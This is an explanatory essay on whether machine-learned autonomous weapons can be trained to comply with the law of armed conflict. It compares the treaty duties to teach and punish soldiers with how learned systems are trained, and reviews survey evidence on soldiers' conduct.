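# Can autonomous weapons be trained to follow the law of armed conflict?

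## How the law uses training and punishment, and what a learned weapon is

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how war is fought. Its central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. The Conventions protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons contain a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer.

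To make fighters respect the law, the treaties require armed forces to teach the rules and states to punish people who break them. Whether teaching or punishment has a working counterpart for a learned weapon depends on what it requires of the person being taught or punished.

### Three rules for attacks

Additional Protocol I covers wars between states. Its official text is in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that has promoted this body of law since 1863. Three of the Protocol's rules apply to almost every attack.

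- Distinction (Article 48) obliges the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 adds a rule for doubt: a person whose status is unclear counts as a civilian.
- Proportionality (Article 51) bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
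- Precautions (Article 57) oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that avoid or reduce civilian harm. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

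### The duty to teach

Efforts to teach soldiers the law of armed conflict began soon after the first Geneva Convention of 1864. In 1869 a Red Cross conference in Berlin recommended that governments publicise the convention, especially among soldiers. Gustave Moynier, a founder of the ICRC, argued that its spirit had to enter soldiers' customs. *Solving the conundrum between military training, prevention and compliance*, a doctoral thesis by Bates (2018), traces how the idea became a treaty duty. The Geneva Convention of 1906 required governments to acquaint their troops with its provisions. Hague Convention IV of 1907 required them to "issue instructions" to their land forces, but Bates points out that "instructions" there meant orders rather than lessons. The 1929 Convention on the wounded and sick returned to requiring teaching in the modern sense.

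The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions agreed that too few soldiers knew the 1929 text, according to *The obligation to disseminate IHL*, a lecture by Spijk, a retired brigadier general. All four Conventions therefore contain nearly the same article (47, 48, 127 and 144 respectively). States undertake, in peace and in war, to spread the text as widely as possible and to include its study in their programmes of military instruction, so that all their armed forces come to know its principles. *Article 47* (1952), the ICRC's commentary on that article of the First Convention, counts ignorance among the Conventions' worst enemies. It suggests that recruits may need only the guiding principles, that commanding officers need thorough knowledge, and that everyone should have a refresher course when the army mobilises.

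Article 83 of Additional Protocol I repeats the duty, and other articles assign parts of it to particular people. Under Article 82, states must make legal advisers available to commanders, to advise them on applying the law and teaching it. Under Article 87, commanders must ensure that members of the armed forces under their command are aware of their obligations. Additional Protocol II extends the duty to civil wars. The ICRC's *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal factsheet, treats instruction of the armed forces as a duty under customary law as well. It also recommends that armed forces build the law into their handbooks, exercises, planning procedures and rules of engagement, so that soldiers also encounter it outside the classroom.

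States were much less willing to have their teaching monitored. A draft third paragraph of Article 83 would have required them to report on it every four years. According to Bates, the Soviet Union and 16 other states objected in committee, and the committee narrowly approved the paragraph, but the full conference rejected it. The final article states the duty briefly, with little guidance on method and no monitoring. Bates finds that the duty rests on an assumption that soldiers who know the rules will break them less often, which later research has put in doubt.

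### The duty to punish

States took longer to make punishment a treaty duty. The early conventions mostly bound states towards one another and left the punishment of individuals to custom. In 1949 states included an article on penal sanctions in each Geneva Convention (Articles 49, 50, 129 and 146). *Article 129* (2021), a chapter of a commentary on the Third Convention, calls the resulting system "a remarkable innovation". Each state must pass criminal laws against "grave breaches", the most serious violations, including the wilful killing of protected persons. It must also search for people suspected of committing or ordering such acts, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will.

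Article 85 of Additional Protocol I adds battlefield offences to the list of grave breaches. They include making civilians the object of attack, launching an indiscriminate attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian loss, and attacking a person in the knowledge that he is hors de combat. Each of these is a grave breach only if someone commits it wilfully and it causes death or serious injury. The same article classes grave breaches as war crimes. Under Article 86, a superior can be held responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew, or had information that should have led him to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and he did not take all feasible measures within his power to stop it.

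Military discipline is broader than criminal law. Article 43, which defines armed forces, requires them to be under a command responsible to its side for the conduct of its subordinates, and to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. An armed force that never disciplined anyone for breaking the rules would fail this requirement even if none of its members had committed a war crime. Under Article 87, a commander who learns that a subordinate has committed or is about to commit a breach must act to prevent it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or penal proceedings.

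States also have to suppress violations that are not grave breaches. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that this can include inquiries into breaches for which no individual need be criminally responsible. This matters for weapons whose failures may not be any person's crime, though who could be criminally liable for them is a separate problem.

### What these duties assume about the person

For training and punishment both to work on someone, that person must be able to learn a rule, recognize when it applies, fear the sanction for breaking it, and choose to act otherwise. The treaties do not list these abilities. Their wording implies some of them, and the others are conclusions that lawyers and commentators have drawn.

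The treaty articles on teaching aim for the principles to "become known" to the armed forces, and Article 87 aims for soldiers to be "aware of their obligations". Nothing in the text requires a soldier to accept the rules or understand the reasons for them. The 1952 commentary goes further and expresses the hope that people will become familiar with the principles of humanity from childhood, until these take root in their consciousness. Spijk likewise argues that the duty aims at internalisation, meaning that a rule guides conduct from within, even when nobody is watching and no sanction is near. These informed readings of the duty are plausible, but they go beyond what states signed.

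The wording of the law also requires an ability to see that a rule applies. Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances" should recognise, as hors de combat. A person can gain this protection by clearly expressing an intention to surrender, which somebody on the other side must then notice and interpret. The duty in Article 57 to break off an attack begins when a fact "becomes apparent", so someone or something must still be able to register it.

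None of these articles mentions fear or deterrence. They oblige states to punish, and a state could punish for retribution, or for the victims, without expecting any soldier to behave better as a result. Practitioners commonly infer that the punishment is meant to deter. Spijk, for example, holds that sanctions dissuade more when they are more visible and authorities apply them more predictably. In a factsheet on penal repression, the ICRC tells states to take the necessary steps before any grave breach can occur. That advice fits a preventive purpose, but it would also make sense for a state that only wanted its courts to be ready.

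The law partly supports a requirement that a person be able to choose otherwise. Article 85 makes a state of mind part of the offence with the words "wilfully" and "in the knowledge". Under Article 86, a superior is to blame for failing to take measures he could have taken. It would be odd to write such rules for people who could never have acted differently, and *The System of Sanctions Established by the Geneva Conventions*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, describes violations as acts that combatants carry out on orders or of their own volition. But these provisions concern individual guilt. Article 48 binds the parties to the conflict without mentioning state of mind, and Article 91 makes a party responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. A party can therefore breach the law even if no individual is guilty.

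The ICRC's 2026 factsheet describes the aim of teaching as a "reflex to comply", and Spijk also wants compliance to become a reflex, through instruction repeated at least once a year. A reflex is roughly what a soldier relies on when there is no time to reflect, so it is less obvious than the punishment articles alone would suggest that the law needs an agent who reflects before deciding.

The duties in Articles 82 to 87 concern states, commanders, legal advisers, authorities and members of the armed forces. The Protocol treats weapons as "means" of combat. Article 51, for instance, prohibits attacks with means that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Asking whether a weapon can learn the law extends the teaching duty by analogy, but the duty itself still falls on the people around the weapon.

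### How developers train a learned system

Suppose developers want a camera system that can tell military trucks from ambulances. They would have to write down what distinguishes the two if they were writing a conventional program. For a learned system, they instead collect many images, and people label each one. The developers then choose a model, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The parameters start out close to random, so the model's answers are useless at first.

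For each image the model produces a probability for every label, and a scoring rule compares this output with the label a person gave. A common rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the picture shows an ambulance and the model gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.40, the score is ln 0.40, about −0.92; a perfect answer would score 0. An algorithm then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and shifts them all a little in the direction that raises it:

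θ_new = θ_old + η ∇S(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, S for the average score on a batch of examples, ∇S for the slope of that score with respect to each parameter, and η for a small step size. After one step, the same picture might get 0.45, a score of about −0.80. Developers repeat the step many times over the whole collection, then check the model on images they kept out of training.

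Other systems learn from the results of their own actions, a method called reinforcement learning. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and earns points for each outcome. Developers can subtract points, called a penalty, when the system does something unwanted, such as hitting a simulated civilian. Training then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. People can also provide the feedback directly by rating or comparing outputs.

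Developers usually fix the parameters before anyone uses the system. The fielded copy still responds to what its sensors pick up, but its mistakes do not change them. If it mistakes an ambulance for a truck on Monday, it will tend to do so again on Tuesday under the same conditions, until developers retrain it and send out a new version. Some designs keep adjusting themselves in use, which makes them harder to test because the system in the field is no longer exactly the one that was tested.

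The word "training" thus names two processes with little in common beyond their purpose. A soldier hears a rule in words, can ask what it means, practises it in exercises and knows that a court may one day judge how he applied it. In the camera example no rule enters the system in words at all. It contributes only through the labels and the score, and whatever the developers left out of these has no direct influence on the result. (A system built on a language model can take written rules as input, but its tendency to follow them again comes from training.)

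Punishment also works differently for soldiers and learned systems. A court-martial follows the act, and the soldier knew beforehand that it might. A penalty changes a learned system's parameters during training, even if nothing in the system anticipates or fears it. Teaching and punishing soldiers are separate institutions with separate treaty articles, whereas for a learned system they are terms in the same calculation. If the parameters are fixed after training, that calculation is over before the first real attack.

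### Which weapons are autonomous, and what is in use

With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches through the camera, chooses the target and fires. Software that advises on targets sifts images or intercepted communications and proposes what to strike, and a person then decides, with more or less scrutiny. As A News, a Turkish broadcaster, explained in November 2026, an autonomous weapon starts attacks itself, based on sensor information and target characteristics set in advance, so its user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

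Autonomy and learning are also separate properties. Not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence; one that fires at anything with a certain radar signature can run on a few fixed rules. Software that only advises people, and attacks nothing itself, may be entirely learned. The hard questions about training arise with weapons that are both autonomous and learned, although a learned advisory system can also mislead the person who relies on it.

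What armed forces use is only partly known. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in November 2026 that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control over the last 500 metres of the approach. These drones fit the definition of an autonomous weapon above if the software can pick or switch targets by itself, but if an operator has already picked the target, the software is closer to automatic steering. The magazine also reported that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used AI-powered weapons and tools, including the language model Claude, in the war against Iran. Detecting a target is not the same as attacking it, and the report does not specify what people did with the results.

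Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. Some of those strikes were by semi-autonomous drones, but Mother Jones does not give their share. A News warns that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. None of these reports documents or rules out a learned weapon that chose and attacked human targets on its own.

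No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but a review conference of that treaty ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference gave a group of governmental experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument whose legal form remains undecided. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of armed conflict, including the 1949 and 1977 articles on teaching and punishment, governs the use of autonomous weapons.

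## Find out what training and punishment achieve with soldiers

These duties assume that teaching soldiers and threatening to punish them improves their conduct. Any comparison between a trained weapon and a soldier depends on how far that is true. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking soldiers questions, because they cannot run controlled trials in combat and armies keep incomplete records of violations. Most of the available numbers therefore describe what soldiers think, intend or admit to.

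### Why soldiers who know the law still break it

In 1999 the ICRC had pollsters ask about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones which rules people should respect in war, and why fighters so often broke them. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard reanalysed the answers for the ICRC in *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004). They also reviewed earlier research, questioned about a hundred combatants and former combatants in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia), and surveyed most of the ICRC staff who worked to spread knowledge of the law.

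People nearly everywhere accepted general rules like the ban on attacking civilians. Agreement weakened when questions were more specific, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. A combatant could know a rule and sincerely approve of it without being ready to follow it in a particular case.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard attribute this gap partly to life in a military unit. A soldier depends on his comrades' esteem, adopts their standards, and shifts responsibility for his acts to his superiors. Superiors seldom need to order violations, which seemed to follow more often from tacit permission or the lack of a clear order against them.

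The rest of the explanation is moral disengagement, a process described by the psychologist Albert Bandura in which people keep their moral standards but avoid applying them. Combatants see themselves as the real victims, point out that the enemy broke the rules first, or use euphemisms such as "mopping-up operations". They play down the harm, which is easier when they kill from a distance, and they describe the enemy as vermin. The process is gradual and hard to stop, because a person who stops halfway has to admit that what he has already done was wrong. Teaching the law at that stage can backfire, since combatants may use what they learn in bad faith to justify their excesses.

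Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded from this that the ICRC should spend less effort on winning over individual fighters and should present the law as law, leaving the moral values behind it in the background. A soldier can stretch a value to fit the occasion and persuade himself that an illegal killing was legitimate. They thought the most effective tools were training, strict orders and effective sanctions, including sanctions for offences much less serious than war crimes. They granted that conduct based on conviction lasts longer, but they were willing to settle for conformity, meaning behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it.

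The study supports its account of the gap better than it supports the remedy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explain in a footnote that "application" of the rules refers to what people said they intended to do. They did not observe conduct or compare forces that punish violations with forces that don't. Their preference for orders and sanctions is an inference from theories of obedience, chiefly those of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied how ordinary civilians obey an authority they regard as legitimate.

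### Whether values add anything to rules

For more than a decade, the ICRC based its policy on the 2004 study and pressed armed forces to write the law into their doctrine, training and disciplinary systems. In 2018, Terry and McQuinn revisited that study for the ICRC in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, using new field research. For the part on state armed forces, the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army.

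In one experiment, Bell asked Australian participants whether they would advise their commander to target an important bomb-maker in a residential area, in an operation likely to cause civilian casualties. Some received no further information. Others read that the unit's legal officer considered the operation illegal, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers' support for the operation fell most when they read both statements. Enlisted soldiers responded less than officers to the legal advice and to their comrades' opinion. In a related experiment, Bell varied the share of the peer group that favoured restraint (25, 50 or 75 percent). Participants in both armies shifted towards restraint, but increasing the share beyond half had little further effect.

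Since the versions differed only in a few words, those words probably caused the differences in support. But the survey stated that the operation was illegal, so participants did not have to notice this themselves. The experiment therefore measures how much weight soldiers give to a rule once somebody has applied it for them, not whether they would recognise a violation. The scenario also did not include anyone who had just killed one of their friends.

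An exercise at the Australian Army's Royal Military College tested something closer to real conduct. Instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. They were shocked when they later heard recordings of themselves, and said that nothing else had taught them as much. Terry and McQuinn do not say how many gave in, but the exercise fits the 2004 finding that approval of a rule is a poor guide to behaviour under pressure.

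The two studies draw different conclusions from this. Terry and McQuinn separate three reasons for following a norm: calculating reward and punishment, wanting to fit in with the group, and feeling that the norm is part of who one is, which is called internalisation. Soldiers in both armies often named "army values" as an influence on their behaviour, and many spoke of personal honour. Terry and McQuinn conclude that law and values together work better than law alone, and that restraint lasts longer when soldiers see a violation as "not who we are" as well as against the rules. They also object that the 2004 study's picture of soldiers without moral autonomy conflicts with court rulings that reject superior orders as a defence.

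The lawyer Dale Stephens, whose 2014 critique Terry and McQuinn recommend, had made a different objection, that much of the law of armed conflict is too open-ended to apply mechanically. Somebody has to decide what counts as "excessive" civilian harm, and that person's ethical outlook will influence the answer. On this view, a soldier who has only memorised the rules lacks the ethical judgement needed to apply them.

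Stephens's objection seems strong for proportionality but weaker for a flat prohibition such as the ban on killing prisoners, where a clear order may be all a soldier needs. Terry and McQuinn's claim that internalised norms last longer is also an inference, because they give no results from following the same Australian or Philippine soldiers over time. Identity can also work against the law. Eleven formal investigations, several of them parliamentary inquiries, looked into hazing and other abuse in the Australian military between 1971 and 2009. New cases kept appearing because small units had their own informal norms and protected their members from outsiders.

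### What intensive training changed in US officers

*Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (Bell, 2024) deals more directly with the amount of training. Bell explains that the US Army trains its officers in three programmes that teach the same norms with very different intensity. The Military Academy at West Point takes four years, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) is a part-time programme at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months. Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees, each at either the beginning or the end of a programme.

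His questions were about what he calls the combatant's trilemma. A commander wants to destroy the target, keep the unit safe and spare civilians, but can usually do only two of these. *How to Train Your Dragoon*, Ratner's journalistic account of the research, illustrates this with an enemy outpost next to a civilian house. An air strike destroys the outpost and keeps the unit safe, but it may hit the house. An assault on foot spares the house but puts the soldiers in danger. Doing nothing protects everybody but leaves the outpost standing.

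In one survey item, trainees said whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start of all three programmes, they were ambivalent or put the unit first. Trainees finishing ROTC and Officer Candidate School gave much the same answers as beginners, but cadets finishing West Point put civilian protection ahead of their unit's safety. The shorter programmes did have some effect on choices between civilians and the mission. According to Ratner, final-year cadets in both ROTC and West Point were less willing than first-years to approve of killing civilians to accomplish a mission. Bell surveyed civilian students for comparison and found no change over their time at university, so growing older is unlikely to explain the cadets' changes.

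Bell's results could have other explanations. He compared people starting their training with different people finishing it, so changes in who enrolled or who dropped out could explain some of the difference. West Point also differs from the other programmes in much more than hours of legal instruction. Its cadets live largely apart from civilian life for four years, among officers whose approval affects their careers. Bell also uses "IHL training" to mean law, ethics and military values together. His results are good evidence that four years at West Point are associated with a change in attitudes, but weaker evidence that legal instruction caused it.

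To study conduct rather than attitudes, Bell surveyed US Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led their units. Veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of armed conflict more often than other leaders. The two groups showed no statistical difference in enforcing general rules, which suggests that West Point graduates were not simply stricter about everything. West Point graduates also seemed to stress ethics and civilian protection more, but Bell notes that these two results fall below the usual threshold of statistical significance because the sample was small.

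The veterans' answers also showed a very strong link between leaders who talked about protecting civilians as a matter of values and units that prioritized protecting them. The link held when Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire and several other factors. But each veteran rated both his leader and his unit, and a veteran who is proud of his old unit will tend to rate both highly. Bell reworded the question and asked it again to rule out chance, but that does not remove this bias. The best support comes from an earlier conference paper, cited by Terry and McQuinn, in which Bell used conflict data from both wars. Units whose officers had more intensive training committed less violence against civilians, even when he controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders.

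### US soldiers in Iraq, before and after ethics training

People who argue that machines need only do better than human soldiers often cite a survey that US Army mental health staff carried out in Iraq in 2006. The anonymous survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in a yearly series to include questions on battlefield ethics. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, The Lancet, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers beside those from the following year.

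| Soldiers who said that they | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

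An official quoted in the U.S. Army summary said that troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited leadership and training. The admissions in the table make that hard to accept as a general statement. But the survey is a poor measure of how often soldiers break the law. It includes swearing at civilians, which is usually not a war crime, and it counts a soldier who damaged property once in a tour the same as one who did it every week. It also didn't record how many searches, checkpoints or firefights passed without an offence, which we would need to know to calculate an error rate to compare with a machine's. The answers come from one army in a long and violent occupation, and soldiers may have hidden their worst acts even on an anonymous form.

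The survey is more informative about when misconduct increases. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct became more frequent as stress rose, and that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a non-combatant. Warner and colleagues later qualified the finding about mental health. In their data, the amount and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and post-traumatic stress disorder was not a significant predictor once they accounted for combat. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a paper on the duties of army leaders, lists low levels of training and poor unit discipline as further warning signs.

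The 2007 figures were so close to those of 2006 that the US general commanding in central Iraq ordered a training programme for all the soldiers under him. A team led by the division's psychiatrist designed a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed with their soldiers how to treat civilians, when to shoot and when to report a comrade. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everybody had taken part.

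Warner and colleagues assessed the programme in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, 397 of whom had answered the 2007 survey a few months into the deployment. About three months after the training, 421 of 500 randomly selected soldiers agreed to complete a second survey. The share who admitted damaging or destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 percent (54 of 397) to 5.0 percent (21 of 421). The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

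Those are large changes for little more than an hour of instruction, and there is reason to be wary of them. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison. The "before" answers covered the first months of the deployment, and the "after" answers covered a much later period. Because misconduct is strongly associated with combat, it might have fallen without any training if the brigade saw less fighting in the later period. Soldiers had also just heard from their own commanders which answers were right. According to the medical news site MDedge, Jennifer Leaning and Michael Lappi praised the study's design in an editorial comment in the same journal, but pointed to its reliance on self-reports and to sampling problems caused by soldiers entering and leaving the war zone.

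Even if the whole improvement is real, the content of the lesson may not have caused it. Each soldier heard from his immediate superior that the command cared about civilians and wanted to hear about abuse. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard had blamed many violations on the lack of a clear order, and this message came close to being one.

### Whether punishment deters

There is less evidence on punishment than on training, and it too consists largely of what soldiers say about themselves. Soldiers in both armies in the 2018 study reported that the threat of punishment under domestic and military law influenced them much more than the threat of punishment under international law itself. Terry and McQuinn add that the threat under military law had a strong influence, particularly on officers, but a weaker one than army values and the group's informal norms. Soldiers may have somewhat understated the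 effect of punishment, since most people would rather say they act from honour than from fear.

The threat of punishment depends on how certain the punishment is and how severe. The difference that soldiers saw between military and international law probably has more to do with certainty than severity. A court-martial belongs to an institution that soldiers deal with daily, while a war crimes trial before an international court is a remote prospect for nearly all of them. But soldiers may also know military law better, and the published results do not separate the two explanations.

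The certainty of punishment usually depends first on a witness coming forward. In 2007 only 41 percent of US soldiers in Iraq said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. If five such soldiers witnessed a killing and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 93 percent (1 − 0.59⁵). But in a close unit, loyalty that keeps one soldier silent tends to keep the others silent too, so the real chance could be far lower.

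The Brereton inquiry, an official inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan, found credible evidence of 23 incidents between 2005 and 2016 in which soldiers unlawfully killed non-combatants or people who were hors de combat, or had them killed. None of the accounts included a claim that the killings had been lawful. Some soldiers carried spare weapons or radios to place beside a body before the official photographs. The practice probably began as a way to avoid questions when someone they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed, and soldiers later used it to hide murders. The possibility of an investigation led these soldiers to plant evidence, but it did not prevent the murders.

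The effect of severe punishment is harder to isolate. Two Colombian guerrilla movements, the FARC-EP and the ELN, both punished rape with death, and Terry and McQuinn report that both committed it rarely compared with the country's paramilitary groups, although victims often do not report rape. But both movements also worked hard to reshape their members' beliefs, and the FARC-EP filled its fighters' days with drill, political lessons and supervision. The ELN had less control over its fighters and still had a low rate, which suggests that fear of being caught was not the whole explanation. The FARC-EP's discipline enforced the movement's own rules, which only partly overlapped with the law, and the group also carried out massacres and kidnappings that its leaders considered justified.

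Researchers cannot tell from surveys of soldiers whether prosecutions reduce war crimes, because that is a question about conduct across whole wars. The question is most often asked about the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. To measure the court's effect, researchers would have to compare wars in which it can act with similar wars in which it cannot, and such wars are hard to match. Prosecutors open cases where atrocities are already severe, and governments that join the court may already have been more inclined to restraint. A fall in killings after an indictment could also result from a ceasefire or a defeat.

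If the court has an effect, it should mainly be to make punishment more certain. It can try people whose own state would never charge them, but many national courts can also impose its heaviest sentence, life imprisonment. It tries few people, most of them leaders or commanders, so any effect on a private at a checkpoint would have to come through his superiors' orders and discipline.

### How far the assumption holds

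Knowing the rules does little by itself. The evidence for training is stronger when the training is long and practical and soldiers' own leaders support it. Results from the Australian, Philippine and US armies support this, as do conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan. Trained soldiers know which answers their army wants, so the true effects are probably smaller than the surveys indicate. Punishment plausibly restrains soldiers when it is likely and immediate, but none of these surveys gives a usable figure for how much.

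Training and punishment also mainly affect what soldiers intend to do, but some of the worst harm to civilians comes from error. The US aircrew that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believed it was firing at a different building, which insurgents had taken over. Military investigators found faulty equipment, an inexperienced crew and several departures from procedure, but no intention to hit a hospital. More legal training or a harsher penalty for attacking hospitals would probably not have helped the crew identify the building correctly.

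The human baseline therefore varies even for a single soldier, who may behave differently after a comrade's death, under a different sergeant or after several nights without sleep. Training also works on him largely because he belongs to a group. He wants his comrades' respect, copies his sergeant and has an idea of the kind of soldier he is. A system trained on labelled images lacks these social influences, so any restraint it shows must come from another source.

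## Decide what compliance means for a system that does not reflect

Soldiers may obey the law of armed conflict from conviction, out of habit, on orders, to keep their comrades' respect or for fear of a court-martial. If they act lawfully, hardly anyone asks why. The question is harder to avoid with a weapon trained by machine learning, because it has none of the usual human reasons. Lawyers and philosophers who argue about whether such a weapon could "comply" often mean different things by the word, so an objection that is decisive under one meaning can be irrelevant under another.

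### Three things compliance can mean

Conformity means the weapon's acts match what the law requires, whatever produces them. To establish it, someone has to choose a range of situations, decide what the lawful response is in each, and count how often the weapon gives it. The result is an error rate that holds for those situations.

A weapon follows a rule when it acts as it does because of the rule. Two weapons could have identical records even if only one of them follows the rule, so counting successes cannot show whether a weapon does. Investigators would need evidence of what causes its behavior. They could, for instance, change only the legally relevant fact in a scene and check whether the weapon responds differently.

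Another possibility is that only people can comply with the law. On this view, an autonomous weapon is an instrument with no duties, like an artillery shell, and the law applies to the people who plan, order and launch the attack. They can use a crude weapon lawfully or a very accurate one unlawfully, depending on what they know about it, where and when they use it, and what limits they set on it.

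The Phalanx, a gun system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching US warships, shows how much these standards can differ. The lawyer Corn (2016) points out in *Autonomous weapons systems* that it has no real ability to tell a lawful target from a civilian object. But it seldom needs that ability, because hardly anything other than an incoming missile flies low and fast towards a warship. The Phalanx conforms to the duty of distinction almost all the time without following any rule about civilians, and its users comply by switching it on in the right place. An anti-personnel landmine cannot distinguish either, but civilians walk where soldiers walk, and most states have banned these mines.

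### What it takes to follow a rule

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2024) makes the most detailed case for demanding rule-following. Schieman works at West Point and is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that robots might obey the law of armed conflict more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman agrees that it would be hard to find a better moral reason for building autonomous weapons, but he thinks Arkin underrates what soldiers achieve. He argues that, with rare exceptions, even soldiers who break the law understand what it requires of them, and he doubts that any machine does.

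He takes his account of rule-following from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. The agent must accept the rule and behave as it requires, and the acceptance must both explain the behaviour and make it rational. This excludes behaviour that matches a rule by accident. A man typing with his shoes on conforms to a possible rule that everyone must wear shoes at the computer, but he is not following it, because the rule has no influence on what he does. Similarly, a weapon that never fires at ambulances because none has ever come within range conforms to the ban on attacking them without following it.

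On this account, Schieman finds three difficulties for anyone who wants to build a machine that follows the law.

Legal rules are of different kinds. Some are commands, like a mother's rule that if the dishwasher is empty, her son must rinse his dish and put it in. Others, like the rules of chess, grant permissions or impose requirements only on people who take part in a practice. Rules also range from concrete to abstract and from restrictive to permissive. Legal philosophers still disagree about what law consists of. John Austin thought it was a sovereign's commands backed by sanctions, H. L. A. Hart thought it was social rules, and Ronald Dworkin added moral principles. Soldiers don't need to settle this because they grasp the differences intuitively, but a programmer has to represent them. This is hardest for someone who writes the law out by hand. Developers of a learned system can avoid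 the difficulty by training on examples, although they then face other problems.

Another difficulty is vagueness. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties, in operations at sea or in the air, to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How much this rule forbids depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Research that Schieman cites suggests that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the meaning may vary between communities. Schieman gives the everyday example of telling his son not to hit people. He means something like "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", and even that needs refining. If he instead made the exception "unless it is strictly necessary", the rule would again be vague.

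The last difficulty is that nobody applies a rule in isolation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Someone who knew only that sentence would not guess that lawyers read it as banning assassination and rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", as a US Army manual stated in 1956. Interpretations also change over time. A person following the law has to know which rule takes precedence, compare the case with earlier ones, and adjust their understanding of the rule and the cases until they are consistent.

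Schieman then raises the objection that commanders want machines that act in accordance with the law, and may not care whether the machines follow it in Boghossian's sense. He has some sympathy with this, since everyone in a war might be better off with weapons that merely conformed to the law. But he worries about a machine that developers train on examples of lawful conduct, with no explicit representation of the law. It would not learn that attacking civilians is always illegal, but at best "something closely resembling that law", perhaps that attacking civilians is illegal other things being equal. Because nobody can read the learned rule out of the machine, nobody could be confident that it was the right one.

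Training examples and tests cannot always show which rule a system has learned. Suppose one system has learned never to attack civilians and another has learned never to attack them except in some unusual combination of circumstances. If that combination appears in neither the training examples nor the tests, the two systems will get the same score. A soldier's understanding of a rule is also hidden, and he too learns partly from examples. But an instructor can ask him about a situation he has never met and correct him in a sentence if his answer is wrong.

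It is less clear that the law itself demands rule-following, even from soldiers. Schieman notes that criminal law is greatly concerned with intent, but intent mostly matters once someone has done something forbidden and a court must decide whether he is guilty. A soldier who spares a prisoner only because he fears his sergeant has broken no rule. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard were content to aim for conformity in soldiers, and the treaty articles on teaching require only that soldiers know the rules.

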